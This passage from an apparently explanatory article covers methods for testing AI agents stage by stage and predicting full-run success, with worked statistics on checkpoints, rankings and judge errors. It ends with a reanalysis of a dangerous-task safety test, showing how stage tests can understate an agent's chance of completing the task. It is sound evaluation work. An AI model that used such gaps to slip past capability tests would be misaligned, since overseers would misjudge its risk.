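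The tester can also start from a full run and repair one part of it. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) reports that agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 could do the final statistical comparison when it was tested alone, but never in full runs. The researchers replaced the output of an earlier stage, body-movement tracking, with correct data. The last stage still failed in every trial, so poor tracking was not the only problem. It may still have been one, because a fault in another stage could have been enough to cause the failure.

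### Reporting the result

Peng and colleagues ask testers to publish the stages, the conditions for passing them, and everything the checkpoints contain and reveal. Testers should also report the number of trials and successes, the cost of stage tests and full runs, the rules for including tasks, and any sign that the agent had already seen the tasks or solutions.

The checks themselves need testing. Peng and colleagues cite an audit in which an AI judge disagreed with 1.4% of the verdicts from tests written for the benchmark, but 32.4% of those from tests reused from earlier software changes. Even small errors can distort the comparison between predicted and observed success rates. If each of three stage checks wrongly rejects 5% of good work, the prediction will be 14% too low, while the observed rate will be only 5% too low if the full run has a single final check with the same flaw.

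Peng and colleagues also want the tester to repeat the calculation with other reasonable divisions of the task, chosen in advance. Suppose she tests the specification and price phases together and the agent passes both in 31 of 50 trials (62%). Multiplying this by 85% for delivery gives a prediction of 52.7%, and the residual falls from 0.43 to 0.28, with an interval from −0.14 to 0.70. Both estimates are positive, but the second could more easily be due to chance. If the sign had changed, Peng and colleagues would have her report the range and draw no firm conclusion.

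They concede that their proposal would lose much of its value if the sign often changed in this way, if suitable checkpoints took too many resources to obtain, or if the residual added no information to a simple comparison of clean starts and continuous work. These questions are still open.

### Checking choices and rankings

A tester who wants to predict a choice should compare how often the agent makes it in the test with how often it makes it in full runs that reach that decision. She should also compare test and full runs that have similar starting points, because the overall rate depends on how often each starting point occurs.

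Suppose the pump buyer gives way on price 20% of the time when the specification calls for a common seal, and 70% of the time when it calls for a rare seal that only one factory makes. A test with only common seals predicts 20%. If the agent's own specifications call for the rare seal 40% of the time, the true rate is 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 70%, or 40%. The test result is correct for common seals, but the forecast is half the true rate. To correct it, the tester needs to test the rare seal too, and to run the specification phase enough times to estimate how often the agent chooses each seal. She doesn't need to continue those runs through the negotiation.

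To check a ranking, a tester runs all the agents on the same tasks and sees whether each pair comes out in the same order in the segment tests and the full runs. With three agents, a random order has a one-in-six chance of matching the true one, so one correct ranking is weak evidence. The full runs can also get the order wrong. If two agents truly succeed 40% and 50% of the time, the worse one will come out ahead in roughly one comparison in seven with 50 runs each. Close pairs therefore provide little evidence about whether the segment tests work, and a buyer may not care which agent in such a pair is better.

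### When full runs are too expensive

Even a few full runs can expose a bad prediction. If the predicted success rate of 61.2% is correct, an agent will succeed in three or fewer of ten runs less than 5% of the time. So few successes would cast serious doubt on the prediction, but seven would not confirm it, because seven is also compatible with much lower and higher rates.

Running two neighbouring stages together is another check that takes few resources. In the robot experiment, testing grasping and insertion together revealed nearly all of the loss without running the final stage. This check would miss a problem that begins in the first stage and appears only in the last.

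Without such checks, the tester can still report the test result: "Starting from the reference specification, with no earlier e-mails and a fresh budget, the agent reached an acceptable price in 40 of 50 trials." Any claim about full runs would depend on assumptions she has not tested.

In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) show how much those assumptions can matter in safety tests. They reanalysed a test in which an agent failed all ten attempts at each of a dangerous task's four stages. They asked how many attempts at individual stages the agent could make in the real task before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence.

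Forty failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 8.8% at every stage, since an agent with that rate would still fail forty times in a row about one time in 40 (0.912⁴⁰ ≈ 1/40). If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row. The chance of that starting at any given attempt is about 0.00006, and 169 attempts contain 166 possible starting points, so a limit of 169 attempts keeps the total chance just below 1%. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes in total, and its chance may exceed 1% after just 11 attempts, so the limit has to be 10.

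Both limits rest on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption, which is that whatever happened earlier in the real task, the agent never has a better chance of passing a stage than it had from the tester's checkpoint. Stage tests can't confirm this. Suppose that in 5% of full runs an agent finds a trick that gets it through two stages, and in the rest it fails both. Separate tests would show a 5% success rate for each stage, and multiplying those rates would predict that the agent passes both in 0.25% of runs, when the true rate is 5%.
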